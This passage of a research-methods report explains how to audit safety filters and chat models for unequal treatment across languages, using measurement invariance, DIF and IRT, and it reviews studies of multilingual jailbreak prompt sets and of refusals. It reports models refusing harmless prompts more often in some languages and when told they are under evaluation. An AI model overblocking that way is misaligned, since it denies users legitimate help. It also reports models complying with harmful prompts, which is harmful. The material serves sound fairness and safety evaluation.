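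Partial invariance helps a researcher compare the severity of two sets of texts, but it doesn't help users if the filter that blocks their posts is one of the indicators that failed. One faulty indicator can badly affect even a combined score. Lai and colleagues examined four questions about positive mood from a depression questionnaire that elderly Chinese and Dutch people had answered. One question had an intercept of 1.54 in the Chinese sample and 0.68 in the Dutch sample, and its error variance also differed. With the same cut-off for both groups, the four questions would identify only 45.6% of the Dutch people whose positive mood was truly low. Lai and colleagues estimate that this figure would be 60.9% if that question worked the same way in both groups.

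In one of their invented examples, by contrast, three of four questions had different intercepts, but the differences largely cancelled out. The test still found 62.7% of the affected group's true cases, down from 63.8%. Error rates at the operator's threshold are therefore a better guide to the harm than the number of faulty indicators.

### The alignment method for many languages

Testing every pair of languages soon becomes impractical, since 50 languages form 1,225 pairs. The alignment method handles them all together and does not require exact invariance. Muthén and Asparouhov (2014), in *IRT studies of many groups*, describe how it works:

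1. Fit the configural model, provisionally setting the average of the trait to 0 and its variance to 1 in every group.
2. Search for the averages and variances that make the loadings and intercepts as similar as possible across groups. Every choice fits the data equally well, because a change in a group's average can be offset by changes in its intercepts.
3. Report the remaining differences as non-invariance.

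The penalty in the second step grows roughly with the square root of each difference, so one difference of 0.4 adds about half as much to the penalty as four differences of 0.1. The method therefore tends to produce a few large differences rather than many small ones.

Muthén and Asparouhov applied alignment to 17 questions from a civics test that about 40,000 pupils had taken in 14 countries, in either 1999 or 2009. About 22% of the parameters differed significantly between groups. Their rough rule is that up to 25% is safe, and simulations based on these results supported comparing the countries. *Investigating the Applicability of Alignment* describes another application, with 92 groups.

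The pattern of differences between languages matters more than the percentage. Suppose four classifiers have slopes of 0.6 in both languages and intercepts of 0.10 in English. In Arabic, three have intercepts of 0.30 and the fourth stays at 0.10. Suppose also that the texts are equally severe in both languages, so the three classifiers are too strict in Arabic. But alignment will estimate that the Arabic texts are more severe by 0.33, which makes those three look invariant and the fair one too lenient. Muthén and Asparouhov acknowledge that the method picks the wrong indicators when most share the same shift.

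Such a shift is plausible for safety filters. Sabadin and colleagues note that much of the multilingual training data for recent guard models was machine-translated from English safety data, so different models could easily learn the same mistakes.

Auditors can avoid this problem by using translated texts. If native speakers confirm that the translations are as severe as the originals, the auditor can set the average severity equal in all languages, and the shared shift then appears in the intercepts. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) has suitable data for a related question, because it uses professional translations to compare the scores that language models give to the same instructions and answers in 23 languages.

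### Does the model suit safety filters?

The first difficulty is choosing the indicators. With only three indicators, a one-factor model can reproduce almost any pattern of correlations within a language, so testing the configural level requires at least four. Some filters seem to provide that many. OpenAI's moderation model returns an overall flag and separate category scores, according to *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). The software guide *OpenAI Moderation* lists 13 categories, including self-harm, sexual content and violence.

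These categories do not all measure one trait, since a text can be severe in one and harmless in the others. An auditor could restrict the factor model to the four scores for hate and harassment, with and without threats. But all four come from the same filter, so if it misclassifies an ordinary Arabic word as a threat, they may rise together, and the rise will count as greater severity in the model. Scores from separately developed classifiers are better indicators, though those classifiers may share training data.

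An auditor who has accurate human severity ratings can skip the factor model and estimate each language's intercept and slope by regressing the filter's score on the rating. Researchers can also test whether the ratings themselves are comparable. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) applied the four levels to hate speech ratings, with the raters grouped by personality. An auditor could group them by language instead.

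Scores near 0 or 1 cause another problem, because the model assumes a straight line but scores cannot go beyond these limits. *The formalization of fairness* (2013) lists non-linearity among the problems of using linear factor models to test invariance. Converting each score to log odds reduces the problem. On that scale, a uniform shift of 1 moves a score of 0.02 to 0.05 and a score of 0.50 to 0.73. On the original scale, the same shift would look like a change in slope, and the auditor might report an artefact as a metric failure. The toxicity classifier with typical harmless scores of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese would need this conversion. The conversion does not change which texts the filter blocks, since a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.

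Calibrating scores within each language, so that they match the probability of a violation, can conflict with invariance. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, OpenAI states that its newer scores represent the probability that content violates its policies more accurately. Suppose 1% of texts violate the policy in one language and 5% in another, and a text contains wording that, in both languages, is 20 times as common in violating texts as in allowed ones. If the score uses only this wording and the violation rate, a calibrated score is about 0.17 in the first language and 0.51 in the second. A threshold of 0.5 then blocks the text only in the second language, although the evidence against it is equally strong in both.

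Finally, a good fit shows that the indicators measure something in common, but that may not be harm. Four classifiers that all react to words naming social groups could fit a one-factor model very well and pass every level of invariance, yet overblock harmless mentions of those groups in every language. A better threshold also cannot fix a score that separates harmful from harmless texts poorly. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), a study of tweets in several languages, found no threshold at which automatic detection caught most hate speech without many false positives. Before testing invariance, an auditor should therefore check in each language that the scores rise with native speakers' severity ratings, especially among contrast items.

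## What have these methods found in language models?

Zhang and colleagues tested models on harmful prompts and found that a model's refusals mostly follow one general tendency, that many models are least safe in English, and that some prompts are unusually hard to refuse in particular languages. These results don't show how often models refuse harmless requests. A literature search in December 2026 found no study that used DIF, IRT or measurement invariance to compare how safety filters treat harmless text in different languages or dialects. Unpublished work may exist, especially inside companies.

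### The prompts, the models and the judge

Zhang and colleagues used MultiJail, a set of 315 English prompts with translations into Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The prompts cover 18 kinds of harm, including theft, weapons and hate speech. Most of the 61 configurations came from companies' smaller models, such as GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which now have successors.

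GPT-5.2 scored the 1.9 million replies on a scale from 1 (a complete harmful answer) to 5 (a clear refusal). Scores of 4 and 5 counted as safe, and scores of 1 to 3 as unsafe. The analysis excluded the 0.7% of replies that were invalid or missing.

To check these labels, two of the researchers graded 300 replies, with help from native speakers or Google Translate for those not in English. They agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% and 97% of the replies. Agreement measured by Cohen's kappa averaged 0.96 in English but about 0.73 in Bengali and Chinese, though with only 30 replies per language, a few disagreements can produce such a gap.

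The choice of judge also affects the totals. GPT-5.2 rated 6.6% of GPT-4o mini's replies unsafe, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet rated 9.7% unsafe.

### English was often the least safe language

Earlier research had led people to expect the most unsafe replies in languages with little digital text. GPT models often fit that expectation, with their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese. But 22 of the 61 configurations gave the largest share of unsafe replies in English:

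| Company | Configurations | Unsafe replies, all languages | Least safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 | 4.2–6.6% | 0 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 |
| Google | 24 | 3.5–11.8% | 0 |
| xAI | 16 | 5.3–28.1% | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 2.9–3.0% | 4 |

English was the least safe of the ten languages in 22 of 61 configurations, compared with about 6 expected by chance if all ten were equally safe. But the 22 results are not independent, because 16 of them are from versions of four Grok models. With one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for 6 of 16 models.

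The difference is large for Grok, whose models gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. The gap was widest in the versions that answer without reasoning first, at 35.4% for English and 18.8% for Bengali. DeepSeek's gaps are probably much smaller, since only about 3% of its replies were unsafe overall.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with a sample of XSafety, another multilingual set of safety prompts. The sample had 3,080 prompts across ten languages, four of which are also in MultiJail, and each configuration replied once to each prompt. The researchers left out eight Gemini configurations because of technical errors. Twenty-two of the remaining 53 were again least safe in English.

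The total was the same, but eight Grok configurations were no longer least safe in English, and eight GPT configurations now were. The result is therefore not limited to MultiJail or to Grok, but a model that is least safe in English on one set of prompts may not be on another.

### One main tendency to refuse

Before fitting their IRT model, Zhang and colleagues checked whether a single trait could describe a configuration's safety. They used exploratory factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying traits that could explain a pattern of results. In MultiJail, the first trait was 7.4 times as strong as the second, above the ratio of 3 they required. Configurations that refused one kind of harmful request usually refused the others too.

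The ratio on XSafety was only 3.3, so the case for a single trait is weaker there. The analysis also did not include a separate set of harmless prompts, so it cannot show whether the models that refuse harmful requests most often also refuse harmless ones most often, as Llama seemed to do across languages in the sixty-language test.

### Prompts that stand out in one language

In the IRT model, τ is a prompt's DIF in one language. A positive value means models refuse the prompt less often than expected. Zhang and colleagues found that τ was positive and larger than the language-wide change for 44% of the 275 non-anchor prompts in Javanese, 34% in Swahili, and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages.

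These percentages aren't a very reliable way to rank the languages, because the threshold depends on the language-wide change and so differs between languages. Javanese also has the largest average absolute value of τ, at 0.89, but Korean is second, at 0.78, and Swahili is only sixth of nine, at 0.60.

Among the 100 largest values of τ, theft had the highest average, at 4.0. But at least eight of its 18 entries are translations of a single prompt, the request to hot-wire a car that was mistranslated into Bengali as a request to warm one. Without them, the average for theft would be about 2.1, close to the bottom of the list. The weapons category, which averaged 2.7 over 16 entries, is better evidence that prompts about physical crimes cause particular trouble. On XSafety, the highest averages were in different categories, including attempts to divert a model from its assigned task.

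Language and type of harm together explained only 8.2% of the variation in τ, so an auditor can't use them alone to predict which prompts will behave oddly and has to test each prompt individually.

Models were also more likely to refuse a prompt in one run and answer it in another in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili than in English, so a single run per prompt is a less reliable measure in those languages.

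### How reliable are the estimates, and what do they predict?

To check reliability, Zhang and colleagues fitted the model separately to two halves of the data. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.995 for the safety of each configuration, 0.985 for the difficulty of each prompt and 0.904 for τ. When they changed the software's random starting point, 90 of the 100 largest values of τ stayed in the top 100.

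So τ measures something repeatable, but not necessarily a fault in the models. A bad translation also produces a very reliable τ, because it affects every run in the same way.

The researchers also tested how well the model predicts results they had not used to fit it. They measured this with AUC, the chance that the model assigns a randomly chosen safe reply a higher probability of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

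| Results held out | Best simple baseline | IRT without τ | IRT with τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth | 0.894 | 0.887 | 0.939 |
| All models from one company | 0.863 | 0.807 | 0.834 |
| One whole language | 0.701 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

Removing τ lowers the AUC from 0.939 to 0.887 in the first test. Without it, the IRT model does slightly worse than looking up how often the other configurations refused the same prompt in the same language. This is good evidence that prompts behave differently in different languages. The test is fairly easy, though, because configurations of the same model give almost identical results, so a held-out result often has a near copy in the rest of the data.

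For models from a new company, the simple lookup predicts better than the full IRT model. An auditor who only wants to predict which prompts a new model will refuse may not need IRT.

The IRT model does best when a whole language is missing from the data. In that case τ makes no difference, because it can't be estimated without data from that language. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because it left out the obvious baseline, a prompt's average refusal rate in the other languages.

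### Does more refusal outside English mean more overblocking?

If a model refuses more harmful prompts in Bengali than in English, its Bengali users are better protected. They may also get more overblocking, depending on whether the model is stricter with all Bengali prompts or just better at recognising harmful ones.

The shares of 44% for Javanese and 34% for Swahili count prompts that models refused too rarely, which is the opposite of overblocking.

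Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) provide a useful check in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* because they gave four open models both harmless prompts (200) and harmful ones (199), in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. The table compares English with Kannada under a neutral instruction that does not mention testing.

| Model | Harmless refused, English | Harmless refused, Kannada | Harmful refused, English | Harmful refused, Kannada |
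|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.0% | 14.5% | 71.9% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.5% | 6.5% | 80.9% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.5% | 11.1% | 75.9% | 65.8% |
| Sarvam-M | 1.5% | 6.5% | 82.4% | 77.9% |

In Kannada, Gemma refused more of both the harmful and the harmless prompts, as a generally stricter filter would. The two Qwen models refused more harmless prompts but fewer harmful ones, so they were worse at telling the two apart. Someone who saw only the results for harmful prompts would suspect Gemma of overblocking in Kannada but probably not suspect either Qwen model.

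In all 20 of the study's comparisons between English and an Indian language, the model refused harmless prompts more often in the Indian language, and every difference was statistically significant. For harmful prompts, only ten differences were significant. The model refused more often in the Indian language in three of these and less often in seven.

This is the opposite of most of the studies with contrast items, where models tended to refuse more in English. One likely reason is that these prompts were easier, as the English refusal rates of 1–2.5% suggest. Another is that Garg and colleagues counted replies without substantive help as refusals, and some of those replies may reflect poor comprehension. Akinode and colleagues counted such replies separately in African languages and found that these deflections rose while refusals did not.

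The Telugu refusal rates are probably too high. A native speaker disagreed with 68 of the judge model's 320 Telugu labels, and in all 68 cases the model had labeled an answer as a refusal. Agreement in Kannada was 94%.

Garg and colleagues also found that the wording of a test can widen the gap. Telling the models in an instruction that they were taking part in a safety evaluation raised the refusal rate for harmless prompts from 6.9% to 11.3% in the Indian languages and from 1.6% to 2.8% in English.

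MultiJail contains some harmless prompts. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless based on their English wording, including a question about how to stop criminals from misusing one's credit card. No human panel confirmed these ratings. Zhang and colleagues found no significant link between how harmless a prompt looked and its τ.

The researchers' scoring scale gives its highest score to a clear refusal and has no score for a helpful answer to a harmless question, so a model could seem safer by overblocking on about one prompt in seven. They mention this problem as a weakness of raw refusal rates, but it also affects their own safety estimates.

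### How often does translation change an item?

Dhar and colleagues provide a rough comparison for judging whether DIF in a few translated prompts is unusual. They used ordinary exam questions, where the outcome is a correct answer instead of a refusal. They tested 102 small open models on 250 maths problems in 11 languages, and 103 such models on 400 multiple-choice knowledge questions in seven languages.

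A quarter of the questions served as anchors, and each remaining question was compared with its English version. On average, 48.3% of the maths questions and 31.8% of the knowledge questions showed differential item functioning. The chance of a correct answer typically differed by about 22 percentage points between versions, or 38 points among the flagged questions.

DIF affected 21% of knowledge questions in Spanish, 27% in Japanese and 69% in Swahili. All these percentages exclude the anchors. If none of the anchors had DIF, about 36% of all 250 maths problems would have it.

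Science and technology questions kept much the same order of difficulty across languages, yet they had the highest rate of DIF of any subject, at 45.1%. The overall ranking can therefore stay similar even when many individual questions have shifted in difficulty.

These results measure errors in arithmetic, not refusals, so they aren't evidence about safety filters. But they show that an auditor cannot assume that translation leaves an item's difficulty unchanged. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of cultural knowledge in language models, relies on that assumption and treats any change in accuracy between languages as a change in the model's ability. An auditor who made the same assumption would attribute every effect of translation to the filter.

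### The closest work on filters

The closest example of a single-filter design compares social groups instead of languages. In *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), nine language models rated social media comments for hatefulness by answering ten questions about each. Human raters had already answered the same questions, and a Rasch model had turned their answers into a score for each comment. The researchers could therefore check whether a language model rated comments about one group more harshly than comments about another group when the human scores were the same.

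This comparison covered 14 target groups and showed a significant difference in 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group. All nine models were more likely to rate comments targeting Muslims as hateful than the human scores would predict. They were generally less likely than predicted to rate comments targeting gay people as hateful.

This would be close to the missing study if it compared languages instead of target groups and used the human scores as severity ratings. However, Sachdeva and Boudol used mostly English comments and caution against applying their results to other languages.

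The human scores would also be harder to compare across languages, because the raters are usually different people for each language, while the same raters can score every comment within one language. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, found that people were more likely to see hate speech in comments targeting their own racial group, so a change of raters could change the scores.

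A study of harmless prompts across many filters could start from existing data. The 45 MultiJail prompts that GPT-5.2 rated harmless received roughly 270,000 replies in the ten languages. Native speakers would need to confirm that each translation is harmless, and researchers would then have to relabel the replies as answers, refusals or deflections. But the replies come from only 16 models, so the study could detect only large differences.

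## Does a flagged difference show that the filter is at fault?

By itself, a flagged difference shows only that the filter blocked texts in two languages at different rates although raters had judged them equally severe. The filter may be stricter in one language, but a bad translation, a disputed label or a misread reply can produce the same result. An auditor can test for most of these causes by changing one thing and running the filter again.

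### DIF is a finding, bias is a judgement

Gierl and colleagues treat DIF as a statistical finding and bias as a judgement about what caused it. An exam question is biased if part of its difficulty comes from something the exam is not meant to measure. Their example is a question about where a bird with webbed feet is most likely to live. The Swedish version said "swimming feet", which gave candidates an obvious clue that the answer was the sea. If Swedish candidates did better than equally able English-speaking ones, the question would show DIF, but not because the Swedish candidates knew more about birds.

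DIF can also have a legitimate cause, because two groups may really differ in the knowledge a question is meant to test. Gierl and colleagues call this "item impact". It remains after matching, unlike the raw difference that Dorans and Holland call "impact". For a filter, the corresponding question is whether the policy justifies the difference.

### How reviewers traced DIF in translated exams

*Identifying the Causes of DIF in Translated Verbal Items* (Allalouf, Hambleton and Sireci, 1999) studied an Israeli university entrance exam translated from Hebrew into Russian. It found DIF in 34% of the questions, and in 65% of the analogy questions, mostly in favour of the Russian speakers.

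Five translators first examined the questions and suggested which ones would show DIF, which group would benefit and why. The translators and three researchers then compared these suggestions with the statistical results. They identified four main causes:

- A word was easier or harder than its counterpart.
- The content changed, for example because a Hebrew word with one meaning became a Russian word with several.
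- The format changed, for example because a sentence became longer.
- The subject was more familiar to one group.

It matters that the translators made their predictions first, because people can find a reason for almost any result. The testing researcher Bond recalled in 1993 that he and a student had found convincing explanations for the DIF in a set of questions, and then learned that they had been looking at the wrong set.

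Even careful reviewers have limited success. In *Predicting Differential Item Functioning in Cross-Lingual Testing*, Drummond (2011) asked bilingual evaluators to compare the Russian and Kyrgyz versions of a university scholarship test. Their predictions correlated only modestly with the measured DIF, and for all but one type of question, they couldn't consistently say which language had the advantage. Gierl and colleagues had the French versions of their exam questions translated back into English. Three reviewers compared the results with the originals and found a translation problem in only 8 of the 33 questions with DIF. An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a translation therefore can't conclude that the filter is at fault.

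Revising the question is a better test of an explanation. In *Retaining Translated Verbal Reasoning Items by Revising DIF Items* (Allalouf, 2018), a panel rewrote 37 of the Russian questions to remove the suspected causes, and new candidates then answered them. DIF fell in 27 questions, significantly in 12, and rose in eight. Some of the improvement may be due to chance, since questions chosen for their large differences tend to show smaller ones when retested. An auditor can easily avoid this problem with a filter by running the old and new translations through it on the same day.

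### Did the translation change the request?

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, the gap specific to one prompt in one language. However, six of the 50 most extreme gaps in the languages that native speakers had checked involved severe mistranslations, when chance would produce about two. Both results can be true because native speakers rated only 40 of 945 translations as poor or unintelligible, too few to have much effect on the overall correlation.

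In one Bengali prompt, "drugs" had been translated as "medicine", so a question about selling drugs to children seemed to be about pharmaceuticals. A Chinese prompt asked how to secretly drink someone else's drink, while the English original was about drugging it.

Even an obvious mistranslation may not fully explain a flagged difference. The mistranslated Bengali request to hot-wire a car had a τ of 8.2, but the Thai version had a τ of 7.9, although it is not among the six severe mistranslations. The same prompt also had large gaps in Swahili, Javanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Italian. When a prompt has a large gap in almost every language, the English version may be the unusual one, perhaps because models refuse it especially often. Repeating the comparison with a different reference language would help test this.

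Translation can also make a harmless text harmful. The English word "drugs" covers both medicines and narcotics, so a translator might use the word for narcotics in a question about which drugs a pharmacy should stock for children. A filter that blocks the translation may be applying the policy correctly to the text it received. To find such cases, native speakers should label each translation as harmful or harmless without seeing the English version or the filter's decision. The auditor can then correct the bad translations and run them through the filter again.

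A language model is a risky substitute for these native speakers. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) used one to check whether their partly translated prompts kept the original intent. The model marked 24 English prompts as having lost that intent, even though they were identical to the originals.

A good translation can still mean something different to its readers. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers review 30 prompts with extreme gaps and perfect translation ratings, and the reviewers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One asked for a person's US Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries. In five of the 12, the request seemed less threatening, less specific or different in tone to speakers of the other language.

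Zhang and colleagues consider culture a plausible but unproven cause of some gaps. The reviewers looked only at prompts with extreme gaps, and they might have found as many American references among ordinary prompts from the same set. A fairer test would mix flagged and unflagged prompts and not tell the reviewers which were which.

### Do people agree that the text is harmless?

Disputed labels can make a false positive rate almost meaningless. In the test by Sabadin and colleagues, native annotators labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless French sentences as hateful.

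Carelessness alone doesn't explain the annotators' disagreement with the test's labels. They labelled only 45% of the harmless sentences harmless, but their balanced accuracy was 70%. Balanced accuracy is the average of that share and the share of implicit hate they labelled hateful, so the latter must have been about 95%. They recognised nearly all the hate, but their boundary between harmless and hateful differed from the test's.

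The larger Qwen3Guard model blocked 30% of these supposedly harmless sentences. Suppose there are 100 of them, and the annotators would call 55 hateful and 45 harmless. If all 30 blocked sentences are among the 55, the model wrongly blocked none by the annotators' standard. If all 30 are among the 45, it wrongly blocked two-thirds of the sentences that everyone considers harmless. PolyGuard blocked 63%, so it must have blocked at least eight of the 45.

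Comparing French with English adds another problem. The English test kept only sentences whose labels most annotators accepted, so a gap between the two languages could reflect this selection. An auditor should have several native speakers label the texts in each language and apply the same agreement rule to all languages. Dropping all disputed texts would remove many borderline cases, where overblocking is most likely, so it is best to report results with and without the disputed texts.

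### Did the judge misread the reply?

An audit of a chat model usually relies on another model, the judge, to identify refusals. The judge's errors matter most when they are more common in one language. Suppose a chat model refuses 5% of harmless prompts in both English and Telugu, but the judge misclassifies 10% of the Telugu answers as refusals. The measured refusal rate in Telugu is then 14.5%, nearly three times the true rate. In the Telugu sample that Garg and colleagues checked, all the judge's errors were answers misclassified as refusals.

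Zhang and colleagues graded 30 replies per language themselves. They also checked GPT-5.2 by having Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge a larger sample. The table gives agreement as Cohen's kappa.

| Language | How the researchers read the replies | Researchers and GPT-5.2 | Three judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | directly | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Chinese | with a native speaker | 0.73 | 0.71 |
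| Bengali | with a native speaker | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Thai | with a native speaker | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Arabic | Google Translate | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Korean | Google Translate | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Swahili | Google Translate | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Vietnamese | Google Translate | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Italian | Google Translate | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Javanese | Google Translate | 0.74 | 0.66 |

Agreement was perfect in the three languages where the researchers relied on Google Translate and lower in the three where native speakers helped. This could be chance, but machine translation may also have hidden details that the judge missed, so the perfect agreement in Swahili is weaker evidence than it seems.

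Judge error does not seem to explain most of the prompt-specific gaps. Disagreement between the judges correlated only weakly with the size of the gap (about 0.10). But the judges disagreed on 17.7% of replies to the 100 prompts with the largest gaps, compared with 9.8% for the rest, so native speakers should read the replies behind any extreme result. They should count replies wrongly marked as refusals separately from refusals the judge missed, since an overall agreement rate does not show which error is more common.

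### Did the model understand the request?

Zhang and colleagues suspected that some Grok models seemed safer outside English because they had not understood the prompts. They used GPT-4.1 mini to look for replies that showed incomprehension. It found them in 4.0% of cases in Javanese, 1.8% in Swahili, 0.7% in Bengali and 0.6% in English. Excluding these replies changed the share of unsafe replies by less than one percentage point in each language, and English remained the least safe by at least six points.

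This is good evidence about Grok, but incomprehension may be far more common elsewhere. When Akinode and colleagues tested GPT-4o, it deflected 40 of 100 harmless prompts in Yorùbá. Part of the difference comes from how the two studies classified replies. The Grok audit counted any reply that engaged with the content as genuine, even if the model had misunderstood the question, so it could have included replies that Akinode and colleagues would call deflections.

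A more direct check is to ask the model what a prompt means. When Zhou and colleagues did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using prompts that mixed English with Chinese or Spanish, the model correctly identified both main parts of the request in 70% of the prompts. If a model can explain a harmless request correctly but still refuses it, misunderstanding is unlikely to be the cause. An auditor shouldn't simply discard the prompts that a model fails to explain, though, because this would leave an easier set in the languages the model handles worst.

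If a model refuses a harmless request because it misunderstood it, the refusal is still overblocking. But to fix it, the developer would need to improve the model's command of the language, since making the model more permissive would also let through harmful requests that it misunderstands.

### Is it the language or the script?

The test by Sabadin and colleagues included romanised Hindi but no Hindi in Devanagari script, so the low false positive rates that most filters had for it don't show that these filters are lenient towards Hindi in general. The romanised script explains the word list's result. The guard models may also have had trouble with the script, but the test can't separate this from trouble with Hindi itself.

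An auditor could test whether the script affects the block rate by running the same Hindi sentences in Devanagari and in Latin letters. If the block rate changes, the script is a cause. That would still be a fault in the filter if many people write Hindi in Latin letters, but the developer would know to add romanised text to the training data.

### Translating one part of a request

When a filter treats a whole translated prompt differently, the cause may be a single phrase. Zhou and colleagues split harmful requests into the task, such as "write a script", and the harmful subject, such as exploiting a software vulnerability. They put each part into English, Chinese or Spanish independently of the other and left the rest of the sentence in English, which produced nine versions of each request. After automatic checks, 190 of the original 300 requests remained.

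The table shows each model's refusal rate when only the instruction was translated minus its refusal rate when only the harmful subject was translated, in percentage points.

| Model | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +5.3 | +5.3 |
| DeepSeek | +5.3 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.5 | +1.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | +13.7 | +2.6 |

Mistral refused considerably less often when the harmful subject was in Spanish and the instruction in English than when the languages were swapped. This was the only difference in the table that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Translating the harmful meaning may not be the only cause, because the harmful subject was usually the longer part, so translating it also put more of the prompt into Spanish.

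The same approach could help explain overblocking. If a filter blocks a harmless Spanish prompt but passes its English version, an auditor could translate one phrase at a time to see which phrase triggers the block.

Zhou and colleagues also tried harmless prompts, but their results are inconclusive. Of the 100 XSTest prompts they started with, 50 passed every check in all nine versions. The differences ranged from −8 to +6 percentage points, and none was statistically significant. With 50 prompts, the smallest difference that can be significant on their test is 12 points, which occurs when six prompts change in one direction and none in the other. They would therefore probably have missed an effect the size of Gemini's. The selection may also have removed prompts whose meaning changes in translation, and their human check of the refusal labels covered only harmful prompts.

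### Can a policy treat languages differently?

A gap can pass all these checks and still be intentional. A phrase may be a routine joke in one country and a serious insult in another, and an operator may have good reason to block it only where it is an insult. Zhang and colleagues note, for example, that a joke about people from Turkey may seem more or less offensive depending on the reader's culture. On this view, some DIF resembles what Gierl and colleagues call "item impact", because it reflects a real difference in what the filter is supposed to detect.

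Severity ratings can account for many such cases. If native speakers rate a phrase as closer to violating the policy because of what it means locally, the auditor will compare it with equally severe texts in the other language. A filter that is stricter only for this reason will then show no DIF.

The case is harder when an operator defends a gap that the ratings do not explain. The operator should then write the exception down as a rule, preferably before the audit, so that raters can apply it and an auditor can test it. For example, the rule might ban jokes in a certain language that compare a nationality to animals. The test should include jokes that break the rule and harmless jokes about the same nationality's food or football team. If the filter blocks both kinds, the rule doesn't justify the extra blocking.

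An explicit rule can still be a bad one. Meta's old rule on "shaheed", for example, was far too broad. But because it was explicit, the Oversight Board could tell which removals the rule required and which were mistakes, and could argue for changing the rule itself.

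## How should an audit be run, and what should follow from it?

An auditor should settle the policy and the threshold first, then test comparable harmless and harmful texts in every language and compare the filter's decisions across languages on equally severe texts. If a difference comes from a bad translation, the auditor should replace the test item. If the filter's scores are shifted in one language, the operator should set a new threshold for that language. If the filter recognizes harm poorly in that language, it needs retraining or human review. Reducing false positives in a language can let more harmful content through, so the operator has to measure both error rates again after every change.

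### A procedure in seven steps

The steps below combine the single-filter design with a protocol that Sabadin and colleagues propose for multilingual safety tests.

1. Write down the policy, the threshold or labels that count as a block, the statistical test and the smallest difference that would matter. Do this before running the filter, so that the results can't influence these choices.
2. Have native speakers write harmless contrast items, each with a harmful counterpart. Translation alone tests how a filter handles translated text, which differs from what people normally write. Translated pairs do make matching easier, though, so speakers of each language could write a share of the items and translate the rest. Include the dialects, scripts and language mixtures that users actually write in.
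3. Ask several native speakers to label each text harmful or harmless and rate its severity, without seeing the filter's decision. Have bilingual raters judge some texts in both languages.
4. Run every text through the filter with the settings that users get. If the output is partly random, run it several times.
5. Compare equally severe texts across languages with the Mantel–Haenszel test or logistic regression.
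6. Give native speakers the flagged texts, mixed with unflagged ones, and ask them to look for bad translations, wrong labels and misread replies.
7. Report the matched difference, and give both error rates for each language with the number of texts and a 95% interval. The Wilson interval suits low rates. If a filter blocks none of 200 harmless texts, for example, it runs from 0% to 1.9%.

Repeated runs matter most for chat models. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four small open models on 876 harmful prompts. Each model responded to every prompt 20 times, at four temperatures (settings that control the output's randomness). Depending on the model, 18–28% of the prompts had different outcomes across runs, such as a refusal in one and a full answer in another. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run agreed with the overall result 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at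 temperature 1.

Larsen recommends one run at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. The study's least stable prompts tended to be borderline requests, so harmless contrast items, which it didn't include, may be unstable too.

### How many texts does each language need?

Chance inflates the gap between the best and worst language, so the gap can mislead as a headline figure. The amount of inflation depends on the size of the audit, as Sabadin and colleagues show in simulations where every language has a true error rate of 10%. The table gives the average gap in percentage points.

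| Languages compared | 100 texts each | 200 texts each | 400 texts each | 800 texts each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

With 100 texts per language and an error rate of 10%, the standard error of each measured rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 100), or 3 percentage points. The highest and lowest of ten such rates differ on average by about 3.08 standard errors, which gives the figure of 9.2 for ten languages. Halving this gap takes four times as many texts.

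Sabadin and colleagues also calculated how many texts an auditor needs to detect a language with a truly higher error rate. If the error rate is 20% in one language and 10% in the others, about 200 texts per language give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If that language's rate is 15%, the auditor needs about 800 per language.

These numbers apply separately to harmless and harmful texts, so an audit of ten languages needs about 4,000 texts to detect 10-point differences in both error rates, and about 16,000 to detect 5-point differences. Drawing separate conclusions about each severity level would require that many texts at every level. The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio needs fewer because it combines the levels.

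### Is the gap larger than chance?

An auditor might try to put a bootstrap interval around the gap by repeatedly drawing random samples from each language's results, recalculating the gap each time, and reporting the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

The method fails here because a best-to-worst gap can't be negative. Even if all languages have the same true rate, nearly every resample has a positive gap, so the interval lies above zero. In simulations with ten languages, the interval never included a true gap of zero. It included a true gap of 10 points 64–76% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

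A permutation test works better. The auditor shuffles the language labels among the results, keeping the number of texts per language fixed, and recalculates the gap. The average gap over several thousand shuffles estimates the gap that would arise by chance if language made no difference. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one. Sabadin and colleagues used 5,000 shuffles to estimate the chance gap for each of the five filters they tested.

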